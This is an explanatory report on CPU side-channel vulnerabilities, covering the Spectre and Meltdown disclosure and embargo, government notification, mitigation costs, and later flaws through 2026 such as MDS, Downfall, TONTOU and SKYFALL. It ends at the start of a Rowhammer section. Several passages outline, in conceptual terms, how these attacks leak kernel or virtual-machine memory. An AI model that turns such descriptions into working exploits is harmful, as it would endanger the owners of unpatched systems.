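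KAISER does not protect against Spectre, in which the victim program reads its own memory. The program is allowed to read that memory, so no change to permissions or address spaces will prevent the attack. Programmers can insert barrier instructions that make the processor wait at a dangerous check, but they have to find every such check. In Communications of the ACM's *When Performance Is Pursued Above All*, Kocher pointed out that this is very hard to test because a program with a missing barrier still works perfectly. Making the processor wait at every branch would be safer but would lose much of the speed that speculation provides.

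At the National Academies meeting in October 2018, Kocher argued that Spectre is not really a bug, since speculative execution works as its designers intended. Intel also stressed in its first public response that the chips were operating as designed. Processor specifications guarantee correct results but are vague about what else a program may reveal while it runs. A repair therefore requires new processor designs. Because other equipment keeps using old models, Kocher estimated that vulnerable processors could still be manufactured for up to 30 years.

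### Who learned of the flaws, and when

Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero normally publishes its findings after 90 days, which would have been 30 August. After consulting the companies, it extended the deadline, eventually to 9 January 2018.

Horn left the chip makers to decide who else to tell. Project Zero does not give Google's product teams early warning of flaws in other companies' products, and Horn's email stated that Google itself had not been told. The chip makers overlooked that sentence and assumed that Google already knew. They informed Microsoft and others, but Google's incident response team heard only in mid-July, 45 days after the report. Matt Linton of that team gave this account in TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018).

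Arm, which licenses processor designs, then told some customers about the flaws before others. According to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018), within 10 days it told customers who develop their own processors from its designs, because only they could determine whether those processors were vulnerable. It did not tell customers who manufactured its finished designs until January.

TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports that work on web browsers began only in late October, when Microsoft told the others that it had a working browser attack. This was nearly five months into the embargo, even though browsers constantly run untrusted code. In early November the chip makers, the researchers and a few large vendors met in person for the first time. Until then, Linton recalled, "we were all afraid to talk to one another". At the meeting, a Google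 engineer explained Retpoline, a Spectre mitigation, to Google's competitors. Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, officially learned of the flaws at the end of November.

Some important developers heard even later or not at all. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, told eWeek that Intel had initially worked only with corporate Linux vendors and that kernel developers spent their Christmas holidays on the problem. Debian, a volunteer project whose version of Linux runs on many servers, got no advance notice. Kroah-Hartman complained that Intel had followed its usual business relationships, which did not match how Linux is developed or who uses it.

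Project Zero set the disclosure date but let the chip makers decide whom to tell beforehand, and each chip maker mostly told its own partners. Nobody surveyed the whole industry to find everyone who needed a patch, as CERT/CC had done for DNS in 2008.

### Found again

The idea behind the attacks had been circulating among a few researchers since 2016. Anders Fogh, a malware researcher, twice tried that year to interest members of the Graz team in it. They thought Intel's testing would surely have caught such a hole, according to the Daily Herald's *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*. On 28 July 2017, eight weeks into the embargo, Fogh published a blog post about an attempt at the attack later called Meltdown. The attempt had failed, so many readers concluded that the attack was impractical.

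The Graz researchers changed their minds in the autumn because engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working intensively on KAISER and pressing for its adoption. The engineers sometimes gave no reason, although Linux developers discuss proposed changes in public and normally explain them. Amazon had found that one patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, yet it wanted every Linux user to have the patch. Nobody would accept that slowdown to stop the minor attack for which the team had written KAISER. Michael Schwarz, a member of the team, concluded that the companies must be hiding something much worse.

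In late November, Thomas Prescher of the German firm Cyberus Technology spent an evening discussing Fogh's post with friends, then went home and had working code for the attack by two in the morning. The Graz team succeeded on 3 December. Both groups reported to Intel at about the same time. On 13 December Intel replied that others had already found the flaws, and at first it was reluctant to let the two groups take part. Kocher had found Spectre independently, after a colleague asked whether speculative execution had any security implications.

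These rediscoveries were only partly independent. Fogh's post prompted Prescher, and the Graz team also had the patches as a clue. But attackers could read the same post and patches. At least two teams used those public clues to build working attacks during the embargo. Both happened to be honest, but a government agency that had done the same would have had no reason to tell Intel.

More clues also appeared as the date approached. *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months* (Willison, 2018) quotes an observer who thought the Linux change had "all the markings of a security patch". On 2 January The Register, a British technology news site, reported that Intel's processors had a serious flaw. The companies brought the announcement forward to the next day and hurriedly tried to agree on a common statement. Intel released its own statement at noon, Pacific time. Shortly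 before Intel's conference call, AMD released a separate statement saying that AMD's products were at little or no risk.

The DNS engineers had been able to choose a patch that did not point to the attack. That was much harder here, because Linux is developed in public and the mitigation was a slow and conspicuous change to the part of the system that the attack targeted. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, was shocked that the secret had lasted so long with thousands of people working on it. As in 2008, outsiders inferred the flaw from the fix, and none of the accounts traces the leak to an insider who talked.

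### The government was not told

On 24 January the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced that it had written to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It asked who had proposed the embargo, and whether anyone had considered its effect on critical infrastructure and on companies that did not know about the flaws. None of the seven had told US-CERT or CERT/CC about the flaws before 3 January, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

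In its reply, Intel (2018) confirmed that US-CERT first learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel spoke to the agency later that day and again on 5 January. It wrote that it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but that the leak came first. Until then it had told only companies that could help to protect users. Intel believed that telling infrastructure operators would not have produced mitigations any faster and would have made a leak more likely.

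Intel also argued that the delay had done little harm. It said it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws, and that an attacker would first have to run code on the target machine, which most industrial control systems do not allow.

The absence of known attacks is weak evidence here. Kim acknowledged that Arm had no way to detect whether anyone had used the flaws, and another witness told the Senate that attackers could have been using them for 20 years without leaving a record. Intel's point about control systems is more persuasive for a controller that runs a single built-in program. But the committee had asked about sectors such as healthcare and energy, and hospitals and power companies also have servers and office computers with web browsers. The JavaScript version of Spectre shows that visiting a website can be enough to run an attacker's code.

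Google answered that it notifies the companies responsible for a product and leaves other disclosures to them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. The chip makers pointed to the deadline Google had set. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they mean that nobody had the job of asking whether a government should know.

Intel declined to testify at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 11 July. The committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the announcement, according to MeriTalk (2018). This is consistent with the seven company letters, because the House committee had not written to IBM. Senators had separately questioned twelve companies. Thune's remark, as MeriTalk quotes it, does not give the date of IBM's contact or the agency involved, so it is hard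 to know how much warning the government had, though the warning evidently did not reach US-CERT.

MeriTalk also reported, apparently mistakenly, that Arm had notified the government in advance. Kim testified in writing that Arm did not communicate with the US government before the January disclosure. Arm did brief the Department of Homeland Security before a later flaw, Variant 4, became public in May 2018, and MeriTalk seems to have confused the two disclosures.

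Senators were angrier about who had known of the flaws before the public did. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Intel had told a small group of customers early, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo. Thune said the committee had confirmed that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, also had advance knowledge. Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to tell the government "baffling" and "inexcusable".

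The choice of companies is easy to defend by the ordinary rules of disclosure. Lenovo makes computers and has to distribute updates for them, and Alibaba runs a large cloud service of the kind most at risk. Thune conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". But the senators worried that companies with close ties to the Chinese government might have passed the information on, giving China months to use the flaws against American systems whose defenders did not know about them. The senators did not point to any attack. Still, Intel had cited the risk of leaks to justify not telling the US government, and that argument is hard to sustain if companies it did tell might have had to inform the Chinese government.

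Maggie Hassan, a senator from New Hampshire, proposed requiring the federal government's equipment suppliers to notify the Department of Homeland Security promptly of such flaws. The companies had already begun to change their practice. Thune noted that several had given the government more than a month's notice of the variants published in May.

### Manion's testimony

Art Manion testified at the same hearing for CERT/CC, which no vendor had asked to help with the case. Manion nevertheless judged the process "reasonably successful". Fierce competitors had cooperated, and the large software and cloud companies had applied updates that protected many people at once. Manion thought the companies had followed accepted practice but leaned too far towards preventing leaks.

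Because of that choice, companies that had heard nothing before 3 January had to work out what the flaws were, whether they mattered and what to do while the press was covering them as an emergency. Manion thought the public attention probably exceeded the risk and drew effort away from more urgent security problems. CERT/CC would have told more vendors and other affected organisations, and accepted a greater chance of a leak.

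At a conference panel that Manion moderated the following month, Doerr replied that the chip makers could not risk a leak by telling everybody before the mitigations were ready. Manion agreed about the risk but concluded that CERT/CC's usual advice to keep embargoes short in cases involving many parties applied here too. Public hints about the flaws had begun to appear in November, and Manion did not think a long embargo was likely to hold in a case this large.

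Several of the mitigations were faulty even after the seven-month embargo, but many of the engineers had much less time than that to work on them. Red Hat had about five weeks, and a 90-day embargo that included it from the first day would have given it more than twice as long. Browser makers, who started in late October, would also have had more time under such an embargo, since they spent most of the seven months unaware of the flaws. Intel's own engineers had the full seven months and their first updates were still unstable, so a shorter embargo might well have made their part of the work worse.

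Besides the risk of leaks, the vendors had another reason not to tell governments early. They sell all over the world, and each government is both a customer and a regulator. Telling only some governments would treat customers unequally, and some governments might use the information to attack. Manion took this argument seriously and asked which governments a vendor ought to include. A vendor could choose those it trusted to keep the secret and use it only for defence. Microsoft already ran such a programme, which gave qualified governments notice five days before planned publication. For Spectre and Meltdown, that would have been 4 January, a day after the flaws were announced.

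Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle every large case, and suggested a more formal network of national coordinators. CERT/CC already worked informally with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. A formal network would move the decision about whom to trust away from individual companies, though Manion admitted that vendors might be less willing to take part if governments were involved.

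Thune and Greg Walden, the chairman of the House committee, wrote to CERT/CC that summer about the problem of late notice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes their letter. They were particularly concerned about companies that have to test a patch extensively before installing it, because a patch that arrives on the day of disclosure is of little immediate use to them.

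### What the mitigations broke and what they cost

Their concern was well founded. Intel's first microcode updates, which change the adjustable low-level instructions inside the processor, caused computers to reboot unexpectedly. A Windows update left some machines with AMD processors unable to start. Other updates conflicted with antivirus programs, and some of the affected machines could no longer receive security updates. The worst failure was in Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, which accidentally let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer. For a time, patched machines were easier to attack than unpatched ones.

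Some vendors were also readier than others. By 9 January, Microsoft had patches for 41 of its 45 supported versions of Windows. Microcode took much longer because Intel had to validate it for each processor family, and computer makers usually had to pass it on. Some weeks later, in *Update on Spectre and Meltdown security updates for Windows devices*, Microsoft still described these updates as not broadly available and announced that it was beginning to distribute Intel's microcode itself for a few recent models.

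The patches slowed some kinds of work much more than others. Early press reports had predicted that they would slow computers by 30%. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) compared scientific programs on a computing cluster before and after patching. Programs that ran on a single machine slowed by 2–3%, and programs spread over several machines slowed by 5–11%. A few specific functions slowed by as much as 74%, but most measurements showed little or no change.

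Blocking Meltdown slows each switch between a program and the kernel, so it most affects programs that constantly use the kernel to read files or send data over a network. It has little effect on a program that mainly does arithmetic. This explains how Amazon could see a 400% increase for certain operations while Intel reported minimal effects for typical users. Newer processors have a feature called PCID that speeds up these switches, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that the slowdown from the Meltdown mitigation is almost negligible on them.

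The fixes slowed some machines that hardly needed them. A supercomputer that runs only its own users' programs is at much less risk than a public cloud. But in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018) found significant slowdowns on MIT Lincoln Laboratory's workloads, which were difficult to avoid even on dedicated systems where security mattered less.

The mitigations did not eliminate Spectre. Researchers had published three more variants by the time Manion testified, and two others appeared the day before the hearing. In *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, Schneier saw the episode as a break with the industry's habit of finding flaws in products already in use and quickly patching them.

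CERT/CC's first public advice was therefore to replace the processor. Warren noted in *Intel didn't warn US government about CPU security flaws* that CERT/CC soon changed this to installing the available patches. The original advice was technically right, since only new hardware could remove the flaws completely. But nobody could follow it, because Intel did not expect to introduce its first redesigned chips until later in 2018, and any replacement bought that January would also have been vulnerable.

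## CPU side-channel flaws since Spectre

Researchers have found new flaws related to Spectre and Meltdown every year since 2018. In nearly all of them, the processor does some work early, discards it, and leaves a trace that another program can measure. Chip makers have removed individual flaws from new designs, but the class as a whole remains unfixed because they have kept speculative execution, without which processors would be much slower.

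Chipmakers now handle these flaws routinely. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published over 50 advisories covering more than 200 flaws, some of which still had no fix, according to *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026). Many were ordinary bugs, for example in AMD's graphics products, but such advisories also continue to include new leaks through speculation. In August 2026, Intel released microcode for processors that forward incorrect data during speculation (Intel, 2026).

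| Flaw | Embargo | Mitigation and known cost | Dispute or residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy FPU | Ended early, on 13 June 2018 | Operating systems swap registers at every switch; small cost | OpenBSD, outside the embargo, patched first |
| MDS | September 2018 to May 2019 (about 8 months) | Clearing internal buffers; up to 40% in Apple's tests if programs also stop sharing cores | Researchers said the fix was incomplete |
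| MDS follow-up (TAA) | September 2018 to November 2019 (about 14 months) | Switching off a processor feature, or more clearing | Researchers said Intel had asked them to stay silent |
| Hertzbleed | Third quarter of 2021 to June 2022 (at least 8 months) | Advice to programmers, no microcode; 5–11% in two patched libraries | Chip makers left the repair to software |
| Downfall | 24 August 2022 to 8 August 2023 (349 days) | Microcode; up to 50% on some workloads | Buyers sued Intel |
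| TONTOU | 5 February to 6 August 2026 (182 days) | Linux patch for AMD chips | Intel and Arm declined to add anything |
| Branch Target Reuse | At least 12 weeks, to 29 September 2026 | Linux and Oracle changed their software | Firefox relies on isolation it has not finished |
| SKYFALL | At least 3 months, to November 2026 | AMD microcode and firmware | Servers wait for their makers' updates |

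The first embargo, on Spectre and Meltdown, lasted 216 days, which Manion thought was too long to rely on. Embargoes of about that length later became ordinary. Even the 182-day embargo on TONTOU was about four times as long as CERT/CC's usual 45 days.

### OpenBSD and the lazy FPU flaw

OpenBSD is a volunteer-run operating system known for its attention to security. In the first half of 2018, its developers knew that Intel was handling more flaws under embargo. According to *Speculation*, the slides from an OpenBSD talk that June, they asked to take part and got no reply. They had signed no non-disclosure agreement, so they were free to guess what the flaws were.

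They guessed that the flaw involved the floating-point registers, which hold numbers for arithmetic and often parts of encryption keys. When an operating system switched programs, it often left the first program's values in these registers. If the second program tried to use the registers, the processor raised an error, and the system then swapped the values. This "lazy" method saved time when the second program didn't use them. But as in Meltdown, the processor could execute a few more instructions before the error took effect, and those instructions could leave the first program's values in the cache.

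According to the slides, the developers asked whether the processor did its security checks only when it finished an instruction, and what would follow if it did. OpenBSD then began swapping the registers at every switch, which stops the attack and adds little overhead on modern processors. The slides also include the phrase "NDA signers grumbling".

Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, described the suspected flaw at the BSDCan conference. Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer, wrote a working attack from that description in about five hours. Intel and its partners brought their announcement forward to 13 June.

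Keeping OpenBSD out therefore did not keep the secret, and it meant that OpenBSD had made no promise to wait. Still, a vendor had a reason to exclude OpenBSD, because it could reasonably expect another early patch. In 2017 OpenBSD had released a patch for a Wi-Fi flaw weeks before the agreed date. The finder had reluctantly given permission, but said afterwards that OpenBSD would get later notice in future.

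The talk ended with a plan for the next embargo. The developers suspected they would have to flush something from the cache but didn't know what, so they considered flushing everything and removing the unnecessary flushes after public disclosure. Two months later Intel disclosed L1 Terminal Fault, and one of the mitigations does flush a cache. OpenBSD's approach shows what a capable outsider can do without the details, but it slows down users' systems, and smaller projects may not have anyone who can guess so well.

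### Linux writes down its terms

Chip makers could ignore OpenBSD, but they needed the Linux developers, whose system runs most cloud servers. Intel had brought those developers in late during the first embargo, and in October 2018 the developers discussed how to avoid a repeat. A hardware company might avoid any group already talking to a competitor, so someone proposed a separate contact for each processor architecture. A reader quoted in LWN's *Comments on "Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs"* (2018) pointed out that Intel and AMD share an architecture but not always a flaw. Another reader objected to non-disclosure agreements "exposing you to liability so you can fix our mistake".

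In 2019 the Linux kernel project added a process for handling embargoed hardware issues to its official documentation. A company with a flaw to report contacts a small hardware security team, originally Linus Torvalds, Greg Kroah-Hartman and Thomas Gleixner, over an encrypted mailing list. The team chooses developers who know the affected code and sets up a separate encrypted list for that flaw. The team tells the company whom it wants to add, and each developer agrees to follow the documented process before joining.

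As kernel developers, members agree to a memorandum of understanding rather than sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the company has to trust their word and record. The company should list everyone else it has told or ought to tell, including makers of other operating systems, so that the engineers can talk to one another, which they were afraid to do in 2017.

When the embargo ends, the kernel developers publish their patches to everyone, including distributors, at the same time. The document says an embargo should last only as long as the engineering requires. It warns against extending one to suit a conference talk, because developers must keep adapting the unpublished patches to a kernel that changes every day.

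The process addresses two problems with the first embargo, late notice and separate groups, but only for Linux. It excludes projects such as OpenBSD unless the company chooses to include them. The kernel team can argue for a shorter embargo but can't impose one on a chip maker whose microcode is unfinished.

### A fix that was not finished

The next large embargo, on Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS), ended in May 2019. Processors keep data in small internal buffers on its way to and from memory. When an Intel processor had to repeat a read, it could briefly continue with an old value from one of these buffers, which an attacker could then recover from the cache. The value might belong to another program running on the same core. Unlike in Meltdown, the attacker could not choose which address to read and had to collect whatever passed through the buffers.

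Intel's mitigation clears the buffers whenever the processor switches between programs. That doesn't help if two programs are running on one core at the same time, which Intel's hyper-threading feature allows. Apple let users turn hyper-threading off and measured a slowdown of up to 40% with it off.

Researchers at VU Amsterdam reported flaws of this kind to Intel in September 2018. They told The New York Times in November 2019 that the May patch had fixed only some of what they reported, although Intel's public message had implied that everything was fixed. Intel had asked them to stay silent about the rest, and they had agreed. The second patch, released 14 months after their report, dealt with an attack that used TSX, an Intel feature for grouping memory operations. The attack also worked on newer processors that Intel had built to resist MDS.

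The researchers say that Intel privately asked them to stay silent longer about flaws that even the November patch missed, and that this time they refused. Intel confirmed the technical part of their account. In November it acknowledged that some data could still leak and promised further microcode, and in January 2020 it disclosed two more flaws of the same family.

An embargo on an incomplete mitigation is harder to justify than one on an unknown flaw. After May 2019, attackers knew that buffers in Intel's processors leaked data, and they could test the patched machines. Owners had been told that they were protected, and some might have turned off hyper-threading or TSX if they had known they weren't. Secrecy still denied attackers a working method, so the researchers had a reason to accept the embargo at first. But they could not accept it indefinitely without helping to maintain the false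 public claim that patched machines were protected.

### Leaving the repair to programmers

Chip makers decided not to change their processors in response to Hertzbleed, a flaw disclosed on 14 June 2022. Programmers protect encryption software against timing attacks by writing constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the secret key is. However, a modern processor adjusts its speed to its power use, which depends slightly on the numbers it processes. Two runs with the same steps can therefore take different times, and an attacker who can only measure a server's response times may learn something about its key.

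The researchers demonstrated this on SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. They had told Intel in the third quarter of 2021 and AMD in early 2022. Intel first asked for an embargo until 10 May and then for an extension. Neither company planned a microcode patch. Owners could prevent the leak by turning off the processor's speed adjustment, but this greatly reduced performance, so Intel published guidance for programmers. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their versions of SIKE, which slowed one of its main operations by 5% and 11% respectively.

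The decision is reasonable for a processor that mostly does other work. Few programs handle secrets in a way this attack can use, and slowing every computer to protect them would be wasteful. But the guidance only works if programmers follow it, and there is evidence that they don't. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* reports that user programs make almost no use of IBPB, a processor instruction that clears the branch predictor between programs. The only exception its author had seen was Google Chrome. Even programs that used IBPB would have been exposed on some Intel processors, where the instruction did not work fully until Intel patched it in 2024.

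AMD has since given similar answers to several reports. Its *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025) recommends constant-time code in response to a paper from ETH Zurich. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* says that the attacks in another paper were outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP, AMD's system for protecting virtual machines from the server's operator. A threat model lists the attacks a product is meant to stop. By publishing one in advance, AMD tells customers what they are buying, but it also decides which reports count as flaws.

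Vendors may also refuse to fix a flaw because the affected processors are old. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) concerns processor families that no longer receive security updates. AMD pointed out that the attacker would already need administrator rights, and offered no fix.

AMD publishes some of these answers as "security briefs", which it uses when it has not issued a CVE, the identifier that lets owners and scanning tools track a flaw. AMD's *Security is a Priority* notes that by publishing a brief, AMD does not necessarily admit that any product is affected. A public refusal to patch is still better than silence, because owners learn that they should not wait for a fix. It is also close to what FIRST recommends for flaws that a vendor will not repair.

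### Downfall and the buyers

Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, reported the Downfall flaw to Intel on 24 August 2022. Downfall leaks data through the "gather" instruction, which collects values scattered around memory, and affected Intel's processors from the sixth to the eleventh generation. Intel disclosed it on 8 August 2023, 349 days later. Intel's microcode update stops the processor from speculatively passing on the gathered data. Intel said this could slow some workloads by as much as 50%, but expected little effect on most.

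In November 2023 five buyers sued Intel in federal court in California. They alleged that Intel had known since 2018, from two outside reports, that this family of instructions could leak data, and had kept selling the processors. This allegation is more serious than a complaint about a long embargo, because it would mean Intel knew four years before Moghimi's report. It is also harder to prove, since a warning about a type of instruction falls short of a working attack. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon dismissed a similar case brought by buyers of processors affected by Spectre and Meltdown, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

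Readers at LWN had argued about the same question in 2018. One asked whether a hardware vendor was legally liable if it knew of a defect and kept selling the product without telling buyers. Another replied that software vendors surely don't stop selling during an embargo either. But software buyers usually get a free repair that leaves the product as good as before. Someone who bought an affected Intel server in early 2023 for work that used gather heavily might have lost up to half its speed that August, and could have waited for a newer design if they had known about the flaw.

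### One mitigation after another

TONTOU, published in August 2026, is one in a long series of attacks on the same set of mitigations. It concerns the second form of Spectre, in which the attacker trains the processor to mispredict where a jump leads. *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, traces the history of these attacks.

The first mitigation was Retpoline, which replaces vulnerable jumps with return instructions. A return sends the program back to where it was called from. The processor predicts that location from a separate list of return addresses, so software can put a harmless entry at the top of the list beforehand. In 2022 an attack called Retbleed showed that returns could be mispredicted too. On AMD processors, Linux then routed every return through one location and cleaned up the predictions for it whenever the kernel started running. A year later an attack called Inception filled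 the list of return addresses from elsewhere in the kernel. The next mitigation, Safe RET, adds a harmless entry immediately before each return.

Intel relied more on separating the processor's predictions for ordinary programs from those for the kernel. Researchers got around this by manipulating the processor's record of recent jumps, so Intel added ways to clear or isolate that record. VUSec's *Training Solo* then described attacks that work even if the separation is perfect, because the kernel's own code trains the predictor. In May 2025, Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* announced microcode against another attack, from ETH Zurich, and said the update's effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation.

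Trujillo and Yan noticed that all these defences depend on nothing hostile happening between cleaning the predictor and using it. In Safe RET on AMD's Zen 2 processors, that gap is only two instructions, or six bytes, long. But Linux lets any user set a timer, and when it goes off, the processor interrupts whatever it is doing to run a short piece of kernel code called a handler.

The attacker requests an ordinary kernel operation, such as a file write, and times an interrupt to arrive inside the gap. While the interrupt handler runs, the attacker uses Inception to plant a false return address. When the handler finishes, the kernel executes its supposedly safe return, and the processor speculatively follows the false address to code that leaks memory. To improve the odds, the attacker first evicts the six bytes from the cache so that they take longer to load. With this step, interrupts hit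 the gap 5–12% of the time, or about 2% when the attacker also controlled two of the kernel's registers (The Hacker News, 2026).

On a Zen 2 machine with all default mitigations enabled, the attack read 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found the file with the system's password hashes, which took 18 minutes.

The two researchers notified AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026 and Arm on 21 April. AMD engineers wrote a Linux patch, dated 2 June, that makes the kernel behave after an interrupt as if the safe return had already finished. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to Linux's implementation and lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. It does not mention the patch, a kernel version or a CVE, so an administrator checking whether a machine is protected has to know the patch's title and look for it.

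Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid the researchers a bonus, but decided no new mitigation was needed. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) says that existing guidance covers this kind of attack and that Intel has not seen a complete attack on its processors. Arm also pointed to its existing guidance.

Intel is right that nobody has shown a complete attack on its chips. Interrupts caused mispredictions in 0.22% of attempts on one Intel processor and 0.037% on another, compared with 0.75% on Zen 2, and an attacker would still need suitable code in the kernel to leak the data. But researchers have found such code before, and Trujillo and Yan note that Intel's guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default mitigations don't stop the mispredictions they cause. An owner who follows the guidance therefore depends on the attack being hard to complete. Intel had also said that existing mitigations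 were enough against the earlier attack described in *VMSCAPE* (2025), but in that case its engineers were helping Linux to apply them.

### Branch Target Reuse

Eight weeks later, the VUSec group at VU Amsterdam published another way around the same defences. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns a program into machine code while it runs, and later reuses the memory. The processor's branch predictor may still store the destination of a jump in the old code. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) shows that an attacker can load a small program into the kernel, run it to train the predictor, and then load another program in its place. The processor then speculatively jumps into the middle of the new program, where the bytes form different instructions when read from that point.

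The attack leaked just eight bytes per second on an Intel computer, but the researchers needed only enough data to locate the administrator's password hash, which took three to five minutes according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026).

The chip makers replied that processors can already clear old predictions and that software should use this feature. Linux developers did so in early July, almost three months before the paper appeared on 29 September, so the researchers must have reported the flaw by early July. On Intel and AMD machines, the kernel now clears the predictions on every core before it reuses such memory. Oracle randomised where its GraalVM software puts compiled code.

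Web browsers are the largest remaining risk. The researchers got the basic attack to work in Firefox's JavaScript engine, leaking an estimated tens of bytes per second, but a complete attack would take more work. Mozilla has not yet fully deployed its main defence, which is to run each website in its own process.

### SKYFALL

In March 2020 researchers published a way to extract secrets through the part of AMD's processors that predicts where in the cache to find a value. AMD disputed their findings, according to The Register's *AMD, boffins clash over chip data-leak claims* (2020). SKYFALL, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the second week of November 2026, centres on the same predictor.

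The predictor uses a short code calculated from each memory address, and different addresses can share a code. *SKYFALL* reports that AMD's processors also calculate these codes for addresses that ordinary programs never use, including some inside the processor. An attacker can choose a permitted address that shares a code with a forbidden one, and the processor briefly supplies the forbidden data.

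The attacker in this case is whoever controls the cloud server, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from them. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the operator deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has copied part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it leaves that data there. The researchers recovered a disk encryption key from a test machine, which they had modified to pause at a convenient moment. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing tool to step through its execution.

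AMD's microcode is dated 12 August, so the company knew of the flaw at least three months before publication. But it planned to send server makers the firmware for complete servers only in November, with firmware for embedded processors to follow. The embargo ended before many owners could install a fix. For Mior, a separate attack on SEV-SNP published the same week, the server makers' firmware was not due until December. Fabricked, an earlier attack on SEV-SNP, was under embargo from August 2025 to April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

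SKYFALL can also recover decrypted microcode updates. Chip makers encrypt these updates, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out a flaw from its fix, as Flake and others did with the DNS patch. If attackers could routinely read microcode, it would be harder for chip makers to release a fix before explaining the flaw.

SKYFALL builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025. AMD said at the time that its newest processors, Zen 5, were not vulnerable to two of them, so owners of those chips had no reason to install fixes for those two. AMD corrected this 16 months later, in November 2026, and announced a third flaw.

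Google Cloud customers could be protected only after several steps, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Google had to update the information that its virtual machines receive about the processor. Each customer then had to install a patch from the maker of their operating system and fully stop and start the machine, since a reboot was not enough. When Google announced this, Debian had the patch only in its development version.

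### Has anyone used these flaws?

Nobody has publicly documented a criminal or government attack that used any flaw in this section. When AMD corrected its statement about Zen 5, the three flaws involved were not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and neither AMD nor Google reported any attacks. In 2021, however, the researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits for Linux and Windows on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. They came from a commercial toolkit for testing security, and Voisin found no evidence that anyone had used them on a victim.

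As with Spectre and Meltdown, this is weak evidence about skilled attackers, who would probably leave no record. It is better evidence about criminals in general, because investigators often discover their use of stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs. An attacker who can already run code on a machine also usually has easier options than an attack that takes 18 minutes and fails half the time.

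If attackers have mostly ignored these flaws even after researchers published the code, then secrecy has prevented few attacks and probably caused few. The usual argument for an embargo is that early publication helps attackers before owners have a defence. That argument is strongest for flaws that many people would exploit, and these do not seem to be among them.

The better justification for a long embargo is that engineers need time to avoid a repeat of January 2018, when the first updates crashed computers. But extra time has not reliably produced a good mitigation. Intel had eight months to fix MDS and still missed part of it. AMD's engineers had a patch for TONTOU after four months, and the announcement came two months later, on the day the researchers spoke at the Black Hat conference. Testing may explain some of that wait, but the Linux document warns about such delays.

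Linux developers released their patch for Branch Target Reuse in July without waiting for the paper, and nobody is known to have worked out the attack from the patch during the next twelve weeks. The 2008 DNS patch had revealed the underlying flaw in 13 days, but it came with a worldwide announcement and a request not to speculate. The Linux patch was one of a great many kernel changes, and few people had a reason to look at it closely.

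## Rowhammer, 2014 to 2026

Rowhammer is a flaw in DRAM, the type of chip that almost every computer and phone uses as main memory. A program that reads one part of memory very often can change data in a neighbouring part that it has no permission to use. The flaw comes from packing memory cells closely together, so no update can remove it. Memory makers have instead added protections to each new generation of chips. They kept secret how these protections work, but researchers have repeatedly figured it out and defeated them.

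### How reading memory changes it

A DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The cells form rows, and the chip has to open, or "activate", a whole row to read any part of it. Activating a row moves the charges into a buffer, which empties the cells, and the chip then recharges them. The cells also leak charge on their own, so the memory controller, usually part of the processor, sends the chip commands to refresh every row, typically once every 64 milliseconds.

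Each activation of a row makes the cells in the rows on either side leak charge slightly faster. If a program activates the row often enough between two refreshes, some of those cells lose so much charge that their bits flip. Engineers call the activated row the aggressor and its neighbours the victims.

Ordinary programs rarely do this, because the processor keeps recently read data in its cache and the memory chip keeps the last row in its buffer. An attacker avoids the buffer by alternating between two rows in the same section of the chip, so that each read closes one row and opens the other. The attacker avoids the cache by telling the processor to discard the cached data after every read, which any program on an Intel or AMD processor can do with the CLFLUSH instruction.

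### The 2014 paper

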